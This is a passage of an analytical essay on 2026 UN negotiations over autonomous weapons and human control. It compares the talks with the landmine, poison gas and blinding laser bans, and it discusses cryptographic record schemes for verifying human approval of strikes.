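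Even if Anthropic had won, its limit on fully autonomous weapons would have protected only part of human control. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* relays a *Washington Post* report that the US military used the company's AI to help find and destroy nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Such a limit permits these strikes as long as someone approves each one, however briefly. Armies also don't need a leading AI company's largest model to build a drone that picks its own target, since the Zaporizhzhia drone ran on a cheap minicomputer.

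### The experts' text

The treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members and separate protocols for particular weapons. Members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The phrase let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same draft as governments that didn't. The Dutch chair revised the draft repeatedly from 2024, and by September 2025 a group of 42 countries considered it good enough to negotiate from.

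The experts adopted their final text early on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) finds some merit in the text, which describes what lethal autonomous weapons are, restricts those that can't comply with international law, and affirms that compliance requires human control and judgment. The experts work by consensus, so the United States and Russia also accepted the statement about human control.

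In return, they and a few other governments obtained large cuts. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, so it applies less directly to a drone whose makers leave out the approval step. It refers only to humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law, and it omits ethical considerations. It also drops references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, although a commander who can't predict what a weapon will attack has little control over it.

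The deleted provision most important to nominal control required people to review certain targets that AI had selected. IANS, also relaying the *Washington Post*, reports that the United States and Russia forced its removal. Such a rule would have applied to a system like Lavender.

The American and Russian delegations each brought about ten lawyers and spent about 15 hours in closed session on the text, although it had no legal force. They apparently expected even weak wording to constrain them later, either as the basis for a treaty or as a standard others could hold them to.

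### The vote and the Review Conference

In early October the United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine countries abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea had voted against a 2024 resolution about these weapons. A General Assembly resolution doesn't oblige anyone to negotiate, so the decision on whether to start negotiations passed to the convention's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November.

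Russia blocked the agenda at the start of the week. A majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces changes to the wording over the last two days. Løvold favours a treaty, but his account is detailed enough to show what the sides disagreed about. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal had alternative wording beside it. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which became a "protocol" and then an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

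At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The new wording committed governments to little more than attending meetings, whereas agreeing to negotiate prohibitions would have meant accepting that some weapons would become illegal.

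The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate for the experts to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, again by consensus. In 2028 they will recommend its legal form. A binding protocol remains possible, but the consensus rule allows either the United States or Russia to block it.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia stalled in bad faith, while the Americans looked for a statement that everyone could accept. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays the *Guardian*'s account, adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding text. France had joined 50 countries in October in calling human control over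 the use of force urgent, so a government can apparently support human control without wanting binding rules.

China, Iran and Ukraine were willing to consider a protocol. Few countries have a stronger military reason than Ukraine to let drones choose their own targets, and it has tested some that do. France faced less danger but was more reluctant, which suggests that the danger a state faces does not determine its view of a treaty.

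These positions are weak evidence of what governments would do with a treaty in force, because any state that expected Russia to block a protocol could support one at little risk. But the failure in Geneva is also weak evidence that military competition inevitably removes human control. Under the consensus rule, a single unwilling government can block an agreement, and a government can refuse a ban without deciding to remove human control. The Pentagon, for instance, opposes a treaty but still requires a soldier to authorise each C-RAM engagement.

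### Landmines

Governments that want a treaty could now negotiate one elsewhere, as others did with landmines. In 1996 members of the same convention failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel mines, and Canada invited willing governments to negotiate their own. Fourteen months later, in December 1997, they had a treaty ready to sign in Ottawa. More than 160 states eventually joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did.

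The Ottawa treaty is an unusually close precedent because it in effect requires a human in the loop for one kind of weapon. It bans mines that explode when a person steps on them or comes near, but permits those that a soldier sets off by command, such as the American Claymore.

No member left the treaty for about 25 years. Then Russia invaded Ukraine and laid mines on an enormous scale. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal, and all five were out by the end of February 2026. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining. Ukraine, also a member, announced that it was suspending the treaty, although its terms don't allow a country to leave while it is at war.

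This is about the clearest case on record of military competition overturning a rule that required human control. All five countries border Russia, which was free to use the mines they had given up. Mines also help a smaller army defend a long frontier, because they slow an attacker and need no soldiers to watch them. Outnumbered armies have similar reasons to want autonomous drones.

Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty, so the withdrawals do not show that leaving was inevitable. Norway may have less use for mines because its border with Russia is short and remote, but its government also argued that leaving would weaken the stigma against them. The pattern fits the second version of the inevitability claim, in which competition makes the loss of human control likely, better than the first, in which no refusal can last.

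The mine ban treaty had an effect while it held. Members destroyed tens of millions of stored mines, and a country that wanted them back had to announce its withdrawal, wait six months and then buy or build new ones. An army could have removed a software restriction in an afternoon without telling anyone.

### Poison gas and blinding lasers

The history of poison gas shows that rivals can hold back even in a war for survival. Both sides used gas heavily in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use but not its possession, and the main powers entered the Second World War with large stocks. Yet Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union did not use gas against each other on the battlefield, even when they were losing.

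The law alone doesn't explain this restraint. Each side feared retaliation in kind, especially against its cities. Gas masks had reduced the advantage of using gas, the wind could carry it back, and contaminated ground slowed an advancing army. Restraint was much weaker where the victim couldn't retaliate. Italy used gas in Ethiopia, Japan in China, and Iraq against Iran in the 1980s.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, went further by banning possession of chemical weapons and sending inspectors to watch their destruction. The United States destroyed the last of the members' declared stocks in 2023. The treaty has made chemical weapons rarer, but Syria's government kept using chlorine as a weapon after joining in 2013. It was willing to break the treaty when it believed its survival was at stake and its opponents couldn't retaliate with chemical weapons.

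In the worked game, fear of retaliation sustains restraint because the two sides meet again. That fear works less well for autonomous weapons. A general who used gas knew that his own troops might be breathing it within days. A general who lets his drones choose their targets also risks the enemy doing the same, but he may believe that his drones are better and that he will still come out ahead.

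Campaigners' favorite precedent is the ban on blinding lasers, because governments adopted it before any army had used the weapons widely. The 1995 protocol prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Before the ban, the United States had been developing lasers that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. The ban has held for three decades without inspections. It is part of the convention under which governments are now discussing autonomous weapons.

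But the protocol required armies to give up very little. They kept lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily, and their soldiers could still stop an enemy by shooting him. No army has lost a battle because it lacked a blinding laser. The ban also rests on a simple idea that soldiers share, since any of them could be permanently blinded.

Restraint was easiest, then, when an army had another way to do the job or when the enemy could respond in kind. Rules for planned strikes therefore have a fair chance of lasting, because waiting ten minutes for approval does an army little harm. A rule that forbade drones to attack after jamming cut their link would be more like the mine ban, and a country with too few soldiers might abandon it for the same reason that Finland abandoned the ban. Cheap fibre-optic cable or better radios, which could keep the link working, might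 do more to preserve such a rule than stronger wording.

### Verifying human control

States that wanted to keep human control over weapons would still have to know whether their rivals were doing the same. Fujimoto and Benz describe neutron measurements that were used under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, but the measurements could distinguish them because their warheads were arranged differently.

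Drones may differ only in their software, which an owner can replace the day after inspectors read it. Governments would also hesitate to let a rival read the code, because it might reveal how to jam or deceive the drone. Even reading the code might be inconclusive. Fujimoto and Benz note that methods for working out what happens inside a neural network are still too immature to give evidence that experts would generally accept.

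In a few cases, a weapon's hardware shows whether a person can control it. Nobody can call off a drone that has no antenna, like those at Zaporizhzhia. A treaty could require every armed drone to carry a working communications link, and inspectors could check for one. However, finding an antenna would show only that a person could intervene, and not whether anyone was required to do so.

Gubrud and the German physicist Jürgen Altmann instead proposed asking for evidence that a human had controlled a particular attack. They described the scheme in a 2013 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that Altmann co-founded. For each attack, the weapon system would record what the operator saw, who the operator was and when the order to attack came. The state would keep the record secret.

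The state would, however, hand over a cryptographic hash of the record. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work out the contents from the hash. Suppose a drone then hits a bus, and another government suspects that no person approved the attack. Inspectors ask for the record of that attack alone, so the state's other records stay secret. They calculate the record's hash, and if it matches the one the state handed over at the time, the state hasn't rewritten the record since.

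Inspectors could also check records of attacks at random. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes and machines alone choose the target in 10 of them. If inspectors can select 100 records, they have about a 65 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 10. With 200 records, the chance is 89 per cent. Those figures assume inspectors know about all 1,000 strikes. In a war like the one in Ukraine, where both armies fly huge numbers of small drones and many never return, an army could leave some attacks out of its records.

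A valid record shows only that someone's digital key approved the strike before it happened. An army could let the software use an officer's key, and even if the officer used it herself, the record can't show that she thought about the target. The approval times would still be useful, because if one officer's key approved eighty strikes in an hour, inspectors would know that she could hardly have checked them. That would be better evidence that human control was only nominal than anything Israel has published about Lavender.

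The scheme would need secure recorders in every weapon and an organisation that both sides trusted with the hashes. No government has adopted it. The experts' final text no longer mentions traceability, which the scheme would provide.

A ban without verification can fail for years before anyone finds out. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, and then ran a secret germ-weapons programme for about two decades, until the country collapsed. In the repeated game, a state gained by cheating if it could hide the violation for three years. The Soviet programme needed laboratories and thousands of scientists, which would be much harder to hide than a line of code.

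Fujimoto and Benz also discuss confidence-building measures, which governments used throughout the Cold War. These rely on openness and cooperation and set no limits on weapons. Two rivals might publish their approval rules, for example, or tell each other about accidents with autonomous weapons. In peacetime, neither could be sure the other was telling the truth. In a war, each could take apart captured drones and check whether they matched the published rules, unless the enemy had encrypted the software.
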